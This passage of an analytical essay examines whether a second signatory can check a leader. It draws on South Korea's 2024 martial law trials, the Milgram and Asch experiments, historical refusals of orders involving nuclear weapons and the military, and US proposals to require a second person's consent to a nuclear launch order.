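Yoon tried to bypass the assembly. The court that sentenced him in February 2026 found that he had sent troops there to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). A legal veto was therefore not enough by itself. Newsday (2026) reports that thousands of people gathered outside and that many of the soldiers and police did not try hard to control the area. If the troops had cleared the building before 1 a.m., the assembly's independence from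 Yoon might have made no difference.

### Did the prime minister check Yoon or help him?

The courts' disagreement about Han bears on how a second signatory should behave. Han had wanted a Cabinet meeting. He could have been trying to slow Yoon down and bring in more people to oppose him, or to make an unlawful decree look lawful.

In March 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected the assembly's impeachment of Han and found no evidence that he had been actively involved in martial law (The Korea Times, 2025). Criminal investigators later found more, and in January 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, eight more than prosecutors had requested. The judges relied partly on testimony that he had made hand signals for the numbers four and one to another minister, which they took as a count towards the quorum. They also held that a prime minister has a duty to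 stop such a declaration and can be criminally responsible if he does not.

The Seoul High Court cut the sentence to 15 years in May. It still convicted him of playing a key role in an insurrection but did not accept that his failure to act was a separate crime.

On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned part of that judgment. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*, the majority held that proposing a Cabinet meeting did not prove Han meant to help Yoon. A meeting could not have constrained Yoon, who went straight on television once he had a quorum. Prosecutors had also not shown beyond reasonable doubt what Han intended beforehand.

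Three justices dissented. They thought Han knew the decree was unconstitutional and could foresee that the meeting would serve as a pretext, but did nothing except secure a quorum.

The majority's view is easier to defend as criminal law, since a court should not infer someone's intentions from a proposal that has an innocent explanation. The dissenters describe the practical danger better. If the initiator has already decided and the meeting cannot stop him, attending it helps him and achieves almost nothing for the objector. An official who wanted to obstruct Yoon would have done better to stay away or leave, and then tell the assembly.

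The Supreme Court still upheld Han's convictions over the false document and for perjury. It also accepted that some of his actions after the declaration might show an intention to subvert the constitution. He had tried to collect ministers' signatures and had looked at plans to cut electricity and water to media outlets, according to Anews' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026). He remains in detention while the High Court reconsiders his case.

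### Where the trials stand

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 by eight votes to none, holding that his decree had lacked legal grounds and had not followed the required procedure. In the first criminal judgment to become final, the Supreme Court upheld his convictions for infringing Cabinet ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and then destroying it, and using his security service to resist arrest.

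In Han's case, the same court ruled that the decree was unconstitutional but that each defendant's guilt depends on intent. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*, prosecutors must show that a defendant foresaw the damage to the constitutional order and was at least willing to accept it. That standard will also apply to Yoon's appeal against his life sentence.

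The table shows the main cases as they stood on 4 December 2026.

| Defendant | Charge | Latest result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon | Leading an insurrection | Life in prison | High Court ruling on 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon | Cabinet members' rights, false document, resisting arrest | Seven years | None; final since 9 July 2026 |
| Yoon | Drone flights over North Korea | 23 years, down from 30 | Appeal to the Supreme Court, according to his lawyer |
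| Yoon | Perjury at Han's trial | Acquittal | None; final since 26 November 2026 |
| Han | Key role in an insurrection, false document, perjury | 15-year sentence overturned in part | New High Court ruling |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Planning the insurrection | 30 years | High Court ruling on 26 January 2027 |
| Park Sung-jae, justice minister | Role in the insurrection | Nine years, down from 25 | No Supreme Court ruling yet |
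| Lee Sang-min, interior minister | Role in the insurrection | Nine years, up from seven | No Supreme Court ruling yet |

Yoon faces ten criminal cases, eight of them unresolved, according to Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026). Prosecutors have asked the High Court to replace his life sentence with the death penalty, although South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997.

### How much Yoon stood to lose

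The court found in February that Yoon had meant to seize the legislature, arrest his opponents and rule without checks for a "considerable time", as Arab News reports in *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*. Yoon says he only wanted to warn the public that the opposition was abusing its power in parliament. The insurrection finding is still under appeal.

The judgments are much weaker evidence that he was about to lose his position. His term ran until May 2027. He was unpopular and could pass few laws, but impeaching him required 200 votes and the opposition had only 192. The constitution also protected him from most prosecutions while he was president. Insurrection is one of the few exceptions, and declaring martial law exposed him to that charge.

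His family had more to fear, because the assembly had repeatedly passed bills for a special prosecutor to investigate his wife, Kim Keon Hee. Yoon had vetoed the third of them a week before the decree. One charge in Han's impeachment was that he had recommended such a veto, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025). The Korea Times reports in *Top court finalizes 5-year prison term* (2026) that, since Yoon's fall, courts have given Kim final prison terms totalling nine years. But the reported findings against Yoon concern his struggle with parliament, and none is that he acted to protect her.

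The drone case also suggests that martial law was not a sudden act of desperation. On 4 December 2026 the High Court reduced Yoon's sentence but still found that he had sent drones over North Korea in October 2024 to provoke it and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Yoon says the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish and had nothing to do with martial law. If the finding stands, he was preparing at least two months in advance.

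This makes Yoon a poor example of gambling for resurrection. He looks more like the relatively secure leader in the earlier model, whom even a modest chance of refusal should deter. The simplest explanation for why it didn't is that he did not think he needed anyone's agreement. He treated the Cabinet as a formality and expected soldiers to deal with the assembly. His personal stake became extreme only when that plan failed, which is also when his office produced the false proclamation.

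### Keys held by two governments

Under the British–American arrangement for Thor nuclear missiles, neither government controlled the other's signatory. The United States based 60 of the missiles in eastern England between 1958 and 1963, and the two governments agreed that any launch would be a joint decision. At each site, a Royal Air Force officer held a key needed to launch the missile, and an American officer held a separate key that armed the warhead. A British officer acting alone could at most have launched a missile with an unarmed warhead.

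If the American officer refused to turn his key, the US government could replace him with somebody more obedient, but it could not replace the British officer or the prime minister whose orders he followed. Nor could the British government replace the American officer or his superiors. The formula 1 − rⁿ therefore applied only within each government. Each needed the agreement of one particular other government, so n was one for that decision.

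Like American missile crews today, each officer checked only that the order came from his own government. Any independent judgement had to come from the president and the prime minister. Such an arrangement protects against a reckless leader in one country only if the other country's leader can refuse.

A signatory whom the initiator cannot formally dismiss can still be put under pressure. In 1956 the United States used Britain's need for financial support to force it out of the Suez Canal zone, and it could have applied similar pressure over the Thor missiles. But economic pressure takes days or weeks to work, and a launch decision might have allowed only minutes. Such a signatory may also lose their position in a later struggle, as did most of the OpenAI directors who removed the company's chief executive in 2023.

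The two governments also had overlapping interests, even though they held separate keys. Soviet missiles aimed at the Thor sites would have threatened millions of people in Britain, so both leaders might have wanted to launch if the Soviet Union attacked. The British key mattered most if an American president wanted to strike first, because Britain would have suffered much of the retaliation for a decision it had not made.

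Even then, the key gave Britain a veto over only 60 missiles. The United States had bombers and other missiles that it could use without British consent, and Britain had its own nuclear bombers. If Britain refused, a president could have ordered the attack with those other American weapons, without stealing the key or finding a more compliant prime minister.

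## Whether the second signatory refuses

To block a decision, even a second signatory with a veto, a secure post and separate interests has to refuse someone who is pressing her to sign. Psychologists have studied what makes people refuse under pressure since the 1950s. The historical evidence comes from a few crises in which someone refused a leader or later claimed to have been ready to.

### Milgram's rebels

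In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited volunteers for what he told them was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to test a man in another room and give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the voltage by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The man was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks, though he complained of pain and demanded to be let out. Whenever a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In Milgram's baseline version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to 450 volts.

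*Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes a variant of Milgram's experiment in which two accomplices posed as fellow teachers. One read out the questions, the other marked the answers, and the volunteer gave the shocks. The first accomplice refused to continue at 150 volts and the second at 210, and the experimenter told the volunteer to carry on alone. Only 4 of 40 volunteers (10%) went on to the end.

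Another variant had two experimenters, who agreed until 150 volts. Then one told the volunteer to stop and the other told him to continue. Of the 20 volunteers, one had already stopped, 18 stopped at that point, and the last stopped one step later.

In one variant of Milgram's obedience experiments, an objecting experimenter lost the power to stop the volunteers when he took the victim's place. He demanded to be released from the chair, but 13 of 20 volunteers (65%) obeyed the other experimenter to the end. Organisations may have a similar problem if the initiator can suspend an objector before others have to choose whom to obey.

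Volunteers were also less likely to refuse when they only helped with the memory test and somebody else pressed the switch. In that version, 37 of 40 (92.5%) took part to the end. A second signatory is usually in their position, since she signs and other people carry out the act.

If stopping counts as refusing, the two rebels raised the probability of refusal from 35% to 90%. In the earlier model, a leader with a 10% chance of keeping office is deterred once the probability of refusal reaches 67%, so this increase would be enough. But the volunteers could copy the rebels, whereas the second signatory under a two-person rule is often the first person to object.

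Milgram's results are less reliable than their fame suggests. Most variants had only 20 or 40 volunteers, and the psychologist Gina Perry found in his archives that the experimenter often departed from the script to get people to continue. Some volunteers also suspected the shocks were fake. In Milgram's follow-up survey, about 56% said they had fully believed the man was getting painful shocks, and a 2020 reanalysis by Perry and colleagues found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey.

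Evidence for the effect of rebels comes from more than one variant. In 2014, Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Perry combined 21 of Milgram's variants, with 740 volunteers, and found that 44% obeyed to the end. Pressure from peers to disobey and disagreement between authorities were among the features that best explained the differences in obedience between variants. But the analysis used Milgram's own data, so it has the same weaknesses.

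Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication is less encouraging. He ended the session once volunteers had shown whether they would go past 150 volts, to spare them the distress of the original. In the basic version, 28 of 40 (70%) were ready to continue. In a second version, an accomplice refused at 90 volts and the volunteer took over. There, 19 of 30 (63%) were ready to continue. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

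Burger used one rebel where Milgram had used two, and his rebel stopped before the victim had asked to be released. One person who refuses early, for reasons that others do not yet share, may therefore have little influence. If so, a signatory who sees a danger before her colleagues do would be unlikely to sway them by refusing.

People are also poor at predicting whether they will refuse. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) asked students to write a statement recruiting friends for a plainly harmful study. Of 149 students, 76.5% complied. When the researchers described the situation to 138 others, only 3.6% expected to comply. The 42% of Americans who said in a 2025 survey that they would refuse to help bomb a city may be similarly optimistic.

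### Asch's single ally

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s show more precisely how much one ally helps a person resist a group. A participant sat with a group of Asch's accomplices, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The accomplices all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. Participants agreed with them on about 37% of those trials, though people judging alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Around a quarter of participants never agreed with the wrong answer.

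When one accomplice gave the right answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors. Errors rose sharply if this ally joined the majority halfway through, but rose less if he left the room with a plausible excuse. Participants were also more independent when an accomplice gave a wrong answer that differed from the majority's. So a second signatory may find it easier to refuse after someone else has objected, even if she disagrees with that person's reasons.

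Asch also varied the number of opponents. Participants gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time when one person contradicted them, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. This suggests that a second signatory facing a single initiator of equal rank is under little pressure to conform. Under a real two-person rule, the pressure comes from the initiator's power over her or from other people in the room. If a president announces his plan to a minister in front of three advisers who have already agreed to it, she must oppose a majority to refuse.

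Most answers in Asch's conformity experiments were correct, and critics have long complained that textbooks use the experiments to show that people blindly follow a group. In 1996, Rod Bond and Peter Smith reviewed 133 such experiments from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with students in Switzerland and still found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. Participants also went along with the group's political opinions 38% of the time.

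These experiments put strangers together for an hour, so they can't show what a minister does when her career depends on her decision. They do suggest that, for any refusal, we should ask whether other people would back it. In the historical cases, we can also ask whether the refuser had formal power and what he stood to lose by refusing.

### Schlesinger's instruction in 1974

In October 1969 Richard Nixon ordered a nuclear alert intended to worry the Soviet Union. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, tried to delay it by making excuses about exercises and readiness, hoping Nixon would forget, according to an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016). The excuses may have bought some time, but Nixon persisted and the alert went ahead. The political scientist Scott Sagan reports that a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons came dangerously close to an accident during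 the alert.

James Schlesinger held the same post during Nixon's last year as president. In the spring of 1974 Joseph Laitin, a former White House press official, asked him whether the president could use nuclear weapons without his defense secretary knowing. Laitin also asked whose orders the troops would obey if Nixon refused to leave office and told them to surround Washington, as TIME recounts from Seymour Hersh's reporting.

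Schlesinger later said he had acted on such fears, but accounts of what he did vary. Blaine Taylor, writing for Warfare History Network, quotes him as telling General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that every White House order must come to him immediately. In a version Schlesinger gave to Pentagon historians, the instruction was only that nobody should act on orders that had not come through him. According to Marginal Revolution's article, emergency orders, especially nuclear ones, could go to him or to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state.

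It is also unclear how much the instruction concerned nuclear weapons. On 25 August 1974, about two weeks after Nixon resigned, the *New York Times* reported that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had kept unusually close control over orders. According to TIME's summary of that report, a senior Pentagon official said Schlesinger feared that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly to block the "constitutional process". That sounds more like fear of a coup than of a nuclear strike. The official also called the concern "hypothetical".

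In History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, the Watergate historian Stanley Kutler argued that the whole story was a myth, that it came from Schlesinger alone, and that no document or other official supported it. The messages sent to commanders at the time do not settle the matter. On 8 August Brown advised more vigilance, in wording that Kutler found obscure. The next day two messages went out over Schlesinger's name, one passing on the new president Gerald Ford's thanks to the department and the other pledging the department's loyalty to Ford. Years later General Bruce Palmer, who had led one of the commands, told Kutler that he found the pledge insulting because officers already knew they were under civilian control.

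Kutler also pointed out that nobody has found evidence that Nixon or his staff considered using the military to stay in power. He wrote that by the first week of August Nixon was a broken man who had accepted that he would resign. These points make a good argument that the danger was small, but they don't show that Schlesinger never gave the instruction. Schlesinger could have given it orally, and some journalists have argued that writing it down would have been too risky.

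Brown offers partial support. Taylor quotes him as saying that under normal procedure the president could not get an order to the troops without the Pentagon's knowledge, because such orders had to pass through a high-level command centre. Taylor treats this as confirmation, but a description of normal procedure is weaker evidence than a recollection of receiving a special instruction.

The Pentagon's official history, *The Decline of Détente* (Christenson, Crain and Hunt, 2024), is much more confident than Kutler. Its closing chapter, *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence* (OSD Historical Office), states as fact that Schlesinger ensured Nixon gave the military no improper orders. For evidence, an earlier chapter, *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense* (OSD Historical Office), cites Ford's memoir, a 1991 interview with Schlesinger and an older Pentagon study. Ford was not a witness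 either. He read the story in the newspapers and was stunned to discover that Schlesinger had supplied it himself at a press lunch. Because the official history relies on Schlesinger, it does not independently confirm his account.

Declassified records of conversations don't help much. Schlesinger had breakfast with Kissinger and Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, on 2 August, a week before Nixon resigned. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974) for that day records them discussing oil, arms control and weapons for Israel, with nothing legible about checking unusual orders. The three had breakfast again on 30 August, five days after the *New York Times* report, and the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974) for that meeting has nothing about it either. If Kissinger was the other person who could clear orders, the omission is a little surprising, but they might well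 have kept such a plan out of an official record.

The August memorandum shows how senior officials treated a presidential order they disliked. Nixon had told Kissinger and Scowcroft not to deliver anything to Israel. Kissinger called this "not realistic", and Schlesinger suggested some missiles and tanks they could release. Kissinger then said he had better talk to the president, because Nixon had given orders. Even a week before Nixon resigned, they planned to persuade him rather than ignore his order.

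If Schlesinger did give the instruction, he was mostly insisting on the usual route for ordinary military orders, which passed through the defense secretary anyway. But he had no legal veto over a nuclear order, and Marginal Revolution's article calls his step "completely extralegal". It would have worked only if officers had been willing to keep a president waiting while they telephoned Schlesinger.

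Schlesinger would have risked relatively little by refusing Nixon. According to the official history, Watergate gave him a rare independence, because he hardly needed to keep the president's favour. In June 1974 he lectured Nixon on arms control in front of the National Security Council. Kissinger later wrote that only a man convinced Nixon was finished would have spoken to him like that.

It is less clear who would have supported Schlesinger. Brown might have, but Kissinger was a bitter rival. On 21 July 1974 Kissinger told Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, that "we cannot go through another crisis under this man", according to a transcript in *The Kissinger Telcons* (Burr, 2015). He was complaining about Schlesinger's handling of Cyprus and the previous year's Middle East war.

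Schlesinger had much less freedom under a president whose position was secure. In May 1975 Ford ordered air strikes on Cambodia after its forces seized an American merchant ship, and he concluded that Schlesinger had deliberately disobeyed him. Schlesinger denied it, but Ford did not believe him, and dismissed him that November after further quarrels about the budget. Ford had also been furious when Schlesinger told reporters how he had resisted Nixon with the 1974 instruction, and this counted against him.

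### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were nearly flat, and the heat inside was almost unbearable. The captain was Valentin Savitsky and the political officer was Ivan Maslennikov. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also aboard.

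In the popular version, Savitsky, Maslennikov and Arkhipov all had to agree before the submarine could fire its nuclear torpedo. The first two wanted to fire, but Arkhipov refused and so prevented a nuclear war. If this is right, it is the best example of a second signatory, or in this case a third, stopping a catastrophe.

Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on B-59, gave a different account, the most detailed from any witness. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published it in 2002. Orlov recalled that Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach his superiors, thought war might already have started and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky shouted that they would die but would sink the Americans. Then he controlled his anger, talked to Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe a vote or say that Maslennikov favoured firing.

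In a 1997 talk, which the National Security Archive in Washington later published in translation, Arkhipov said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over the submarine, dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired near it. He said a captain in that state of shock could have taken this for an attack and dived. Some later accounts add that Savitsky did order a dive, and that Arkhipov realised the Americans were only signalling and called him back. This differs considerably from Orlov's account, though both could be true of different moments.

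The authorisation rule is also uncertain. Firing a nuclear torpedo was supposed to require permission from Moscow, but one captain in the group remembered an admiral telling them before departure that they could also fire one if an attack made a hole in the hull. Writers often say that the other submarines needed only the captain and the political officer to agree, and that B-59 also needed Arkhipov's agreement because he happened to be aboard. No published order from the time seems to confirm this.

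Arkhipov may or may not have had a formal veto, but he certainly had standing. He held the same rank as Savitsky and a senior post in the brigade, and he had a reputation for courage after a reactor accident on another submarine in 1961. He was closer to the second experimenter in Milgram's experiments than to a fellow teacher who rebelled.

All three men also shared the same stake, because they would probably have died in the exchange. Unlike the deputy who needs her leader to survive in office, Arkhipov could not save himself by agreeing. Refusing also had unpleasant consequences, since surfacing in front of the Americans was humiliating and the crews got a cold reception back home. On Orlov's account, the conversation may have mattered more than any power to refuse. It gave an angry man a few minutes to talk with two colleagues, which could have helped even if the decision had been legally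 his alone.

### General Milley in January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after Donald Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, House speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned General Mark Milley to ask what would stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's *Peril* (2021), Milley then called in senior officers from the Pentagon's command centre, went through the launch procedure, and told them to follow it whatever anyone said to them. He added that he was part of the procedure, and asked each officer to confirm that they understood.

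Woodward and Costa present this as a repeat of 1974. In a passage quoted by the military magazine Coffee or Die, they write that Milley needed to contain Trump by "pulling a Schlesinger". The comparison is a little weak because the Schlesinger story is itself quite uncertain.

Milley gave a milder version to the Senate in September 2021. He said he had held a short meeting to refresh his staff on procedures they practised daily, and had told the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, about Pelosi's call. He had assured her that the president had sole authority to order a launch but did not carry it out alone. He said he was not qualified to judge Trump's mental health, and denied trying to insert himself into the chain of command.

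The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ in emphasis. If Milley only reminded officers to include him in the conference call, he could advise Trump but not stop him. If the officers understood that nothing could happen until Milley was on the line, he had created a delay that the law did not require. A determined president could still have told them to go ahead without Milley. There is no evidence that Trump considered giving the order, so we don't know what the officers would have done.

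Milley had little to fear from Trump, who had 12 days left in office. Dismissing the country's most senior officer that week would have caused an uproar. Pelosi was already worried, and senior officers had no obvious reason to side with the president. But after Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration withdrew Milley's security detail and clearance and ordered an inquiry into his conduct. Joe Biden had pardoned Milley a few hours before leaving office. An official who thinks a leader will not return to power may therefore underestimate the consequences of refusing him.

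### The Justice Department's threat to resign

Another refusal that month involved a letter with spaces for signatures. Jeffrey Clark, a senior Justice Department official, drafted it in late December 2020 to send to Georgia's leaders. It said the department had significant concerns about the presidential election, which Trump had lost, and recommended that the state legislature meet to consider them. The department had in fact found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. Clark wanted the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue, to sign with him. Both refused, and Donoghue replied by email that there was no chance he would sign anything remotely like it.

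Trump then considered giving Rosen's job to Clark. On 3 January 2021 he called Rosen, Donoghue and Clark to the Oval Office, along with several White House lawyers. Donoghue had already asked the department's other senior officials, who said they would resign if Clark took over. Donoghue later testified that Trump asked, "What do I have to lose?", and that he told Trump he had a great deal to lose. Trump's question is the reasoning of a leader gambling for resurrection. Donoghue and the others warned that hundreds of resignations might follow. After more than two hours, Trump kept Rosen, and the letter never went out.

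Rosen and Donoghue could withhold their own signatures, but Trump could dismiss them both and had a willing replacement in the room. Nixon was in the same position in October 1973 and got his signature from the third man he asked. The difference in 2021 was that the officials agreed to resign together and told the president before he acted. The letter was valuable only if people believed it was the department's honest opinion, and few would have after the department's leaders resigned. In the earlier model's terms, the threat reduced the leader's chance of keeping office even if the act went through.

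The officials probably found it easier to refuse because they knew one another's intentions. Each knew he would not be the only one, like Asch's participants when they had an ally. Their jobs were also due to end in 17 days, so resigning was not a great sacrifice. Officials with three years left to serve might have been harder to organise.

### Why recorded refusals mislead

These cases make refusal look more common and more effective than it probably is. People who refused an improper order have a reason to say so, especially after the leader has fallen, while those who complied usually have a reason to keep quiet or to claim that they objected, as several South Korean ministers did after their president's martial law decree collapsed.

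Suppose 100 officials receive an improper request and 20 of them refuse. Half of those who refuse eventually tell the story, which gives ten known refusals. Investigators discover 5% of the 80 who complied, which gives four known cases of compliance. A historian would then know of 14 cases, 71% of them refusals, although the true refusal rate is 20%.

The bias can also run the other way. An official who deliberately loses a powerful president's paperwork has good reason never to mention it, and the president may not notice. Laird's attempt at delay, for example, became known only long afterwards. Some successful resistance of this kind must be missing from the record, but nobody knows how much.

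A further difficulty is that in some of the best-known cases there was nothing to refuse.

| Case | Did the leader give the order? | Main evidence for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Laird, 1969 | Yes, and it went ahead after a delay | Later historical accounts |
| Schlesinger, 1974 | No evidence that he did | Schlesinger's own statements |
| B-59, 1962 | Disputed | Recollections published decades later |
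| Milley, 2021 | No evidence that he did | Milley's testimony and a book whose author he had spoken to |
| Justice Department, 2021 | Trump proposed the change, then dropped it | Emails, the draft letter and sworn testimony |

Schlesinger and Milley prepared to obstruct an order that never came. Preparing is much easier than telling an angry president that they had stopped his order. The officers below them might also have behaved differently if an order had come. The two cases are evidence that senior officials worry about unstable leaders, but not of how often those officials would refuse.

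Most of the American cases involve leaders who were close to losing power. Refusing them carried unusually little risk, and the refusers could expect the next administration to protect them. A president with years left in office can offer larger rewards and threaten worse punishments. Harold Hering, a missile officer, lost his career just for asking a question about unlawful orders, at a time when Nixon's position was not yet hopeless.

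The outcome of a nuclear incident may affect whether it can be studied, because near misses leave witnesses more often than disasters do. If B-59 had fired its torpedo, the submarine's crew would probably have died, and perhaps nobody could have interviewed the officers who had argued about firing it. A record with no catastrophic failures is therefore only partly reassuring.

### The claim of April 2026

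Larry Johnson, a former CIA officer, claimed on a podcast that General Dan Caine had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes during a White House meeting about Iran. The story spread quickly on social media. If true, it describes the kind of refusal that would matter most to a two-person rule.

The evidence is very weak. The White House denied the story, and International Business Times UK reported that no official had confirmed that launch procedures even came up, and that footage the podcast mentioned did not show what had happened. Caine also had no formal power to block an order. Schlesinger had no such power either, so this does not rule the story out, but Caine would have needed other officers to cooperate, and any of them might have talked.

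Such a claim is weak evidence, as Bayes' rule illustrates. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 2% chance that a general had blocked a nuclear order that month. If it had happened, there might be a 30% chance of a claim like Johnson's appearing. If it hadn't, there might still be a 10% chance, because wars produce rumours and dramatic ones attract podcast audiences. The claim is then three times as likely if the story is true, which raises the story's probability from 2% to about 6%.

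The White House's denial barely changes that figure, because the White House would have denied the story whether or not it was true. Thousands of people repeating the claim online do not raise the figure, since they all rely on Johnson. A first-hand witness, a dated note or testimony under oath would be much stronger evidence, and all three exist for the refusals at the Justice Department.

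## Proposals for a second voice in a nuclear launch order

Scholars, former officials and members of Congress have proposed several ways to give someone the legal power to block a launch order, a power that neither Caine nor Schlesinger had. They disagree mainly about who should hold it, and a president whose own position was at stake could bypass some of the proposed holders much more easily than others.

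In 1972 Senator William Fulbright tried to bar presidents from using nuclear weapons first without Congress's approval, but the Senate rejected his amendment 68 to 10. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing on launch authority, the first by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the senators to distinguish between cases where the military wakes the president about an attack and cases where the president wakes the military to order one (Singh, 2018, *Unchecked and Unbalanced*). Most proposals let the president respond to a nuclear attack alone and add a second person only when the president wants to strike first.

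### Certification by the cabinet

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed requiring two certifications for a first strike. The defense secretary would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could designate someone else to do this. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack.

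The proposal also addressed risks other than a reckless president. Officers might refuse a proper order because it seemed irrational or immoral, and a hacker or rogue aide might send a false one. Officers could obey with more confidence if they received both certificates, and would have firm legal grounds to refuse if they did not.

Under this design the defense secretary authenticates the order but does not judge it, so the veto depends on what the attorney general means by "legal". Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that the attorney general would have to certify that the strike was proportionate, that it was not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would be enough. That comes close to judging the strike on its merits. But a less demanding attorney general could approve any option that lawyers had already cleared, without asking why the president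 wanted it.

NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends a full legal review of every prepared option, followed by the defense secretary's approval. The review should remove some unlawful options in advance, and it would also make the attorney general's certificate easier to obtain when a launch is ordered. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published testimony in which Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the department was increasing the nuclear options available to the president.

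The main weakness is that the president nominates both officials and can dismiss them. Exempting responses to enemy attacks makes this worse, because the rule then applies only when he has time to look for a replacement, as Nixon did in 1973. Dismissing an attorney general during a nuclear crisis would at least alert the rest of the government.

Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a weaker version in May 2025. *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would forbid spending on a first strike unless the president decided it was in the country's best interests and the defense secretary certified that the decision was "valid and legal". It gives the attorney general no role. The certificate would go to five leaders of the House and Senate, whose approval would not be needed. The secretary would have to send it within the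 seven days before the strike, but the bill sets no minimum notice.

No certificate is needed in a war that Congress has declared, after a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally, or in a "launch-on-warning scenario". The text defines this last exception to cover the detected launch of any missile on course for American or allied territory, whether or not it carries a nuclear warhead. A conventional missile heading for Turkey, a member of NATO, would therefore remove the need for a certificate. Rep. Scott Peters probably did not intend this, since his office's one-page summary, *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025*, describes the exceptions as protecting the country's ability to defend itself and its allies from nuclear attack.

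Congress has not declared war on Iran, so the bill would normally cover a first strike there. The second signatory would be Pete Hegseth, whom Donald Trump chose as defense secretary and could dismiss.

### Consent from the line of succession

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2019) proposes that a launch require the consent of two officials in the presidential line of succession. The Federal Emergency Management Agency continuously tracks these officials and can reach them immediately, and the proposal would use the same system to obtain their consent.

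Gronlund's 2025 memorandum to Trump proposes three options. Under the first, only the president could order a particular attack, but either of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House, could veto it. The rule would cover retaliation as well as a first strike, and the Pentagon would brief all three at once to save time.

A president picks his running mate but cannot dismiss a vice president, and the House elects the Speaker, so neither needs the president's continuing goodwill to keep the post. The vice president also has an unusual personal stake, because he takes over if the president is removed. JD Vance already has his own briefcase and a code that the Pentagon would activate only if he became president. His place in the succession makes him less dependent on Trump's survival than a cabinet minister would be, although a vice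 president who hopes to win the next election may still want the president to look successful.

The Speaker's independence from the president depends on which party controls the House. Republicans controlled it throughout 2026, so Trump would have needed the consent of two people from his own party. From January 2027 a Democratic majority will choose the Speaker, so the same rule would require the consent of one opponent.

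Either signatory can block the order, so neither has to be very likely to refuse. In the earlier model, a 67% chance of refusal deterred the threatened leader. Two signatories who decide independently reach that chance if each refuses about 42% of the time. If they tend to refuse the same orders, each has to refuse more often.

Gronlund's second option replaces these two with any two other officials, such as the secretaries of state and defense. They would know more about how foreign governments and armies might respond, but the president could dismiss them both. Gronlund prefers the first option, partly because the law already designates the people next in line to the presidency as possible commanders-in-chief. Her third option, which would apply only to a first strike, is a vote in both houses of Congress.

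### A designated outsider

In *A Nuclear Strike Should Require More than One Person’s Order* (Defense One, 2020), the retired diplomat Steven Pifer suggested that the president share authority over a first strike with one named person. This person would normally come from outside the president's chain of command, which rules out cabinet members and military officers. Pifer's candidates were the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader, the chief justice and, as a possible exception to this rule, the vice president.

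The second person would receive briefings and something like the president's briefcase. A chief justice would have to learn about nuclear strategy, but could do so over months instead of during the crisis.

A refusal would only delay the order, which gives the president a reason to ask again with better evidence, or just with more pressure. Pifer did not settle who would designate the second person. If the president could name anyone outside the cabinet, he might choose a friend. Assigning the role by law to an office, such as the Speaker's, would prevent him from choosing the most compliant candidate.

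### A vote in Congress

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, have repeatedly introduced a bill that would give Congress as a whole the decision on a first nuclear strike. The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would forbid spending on such a strike unless Congress had passed a declaration of war that "expressly authorizes such strike".

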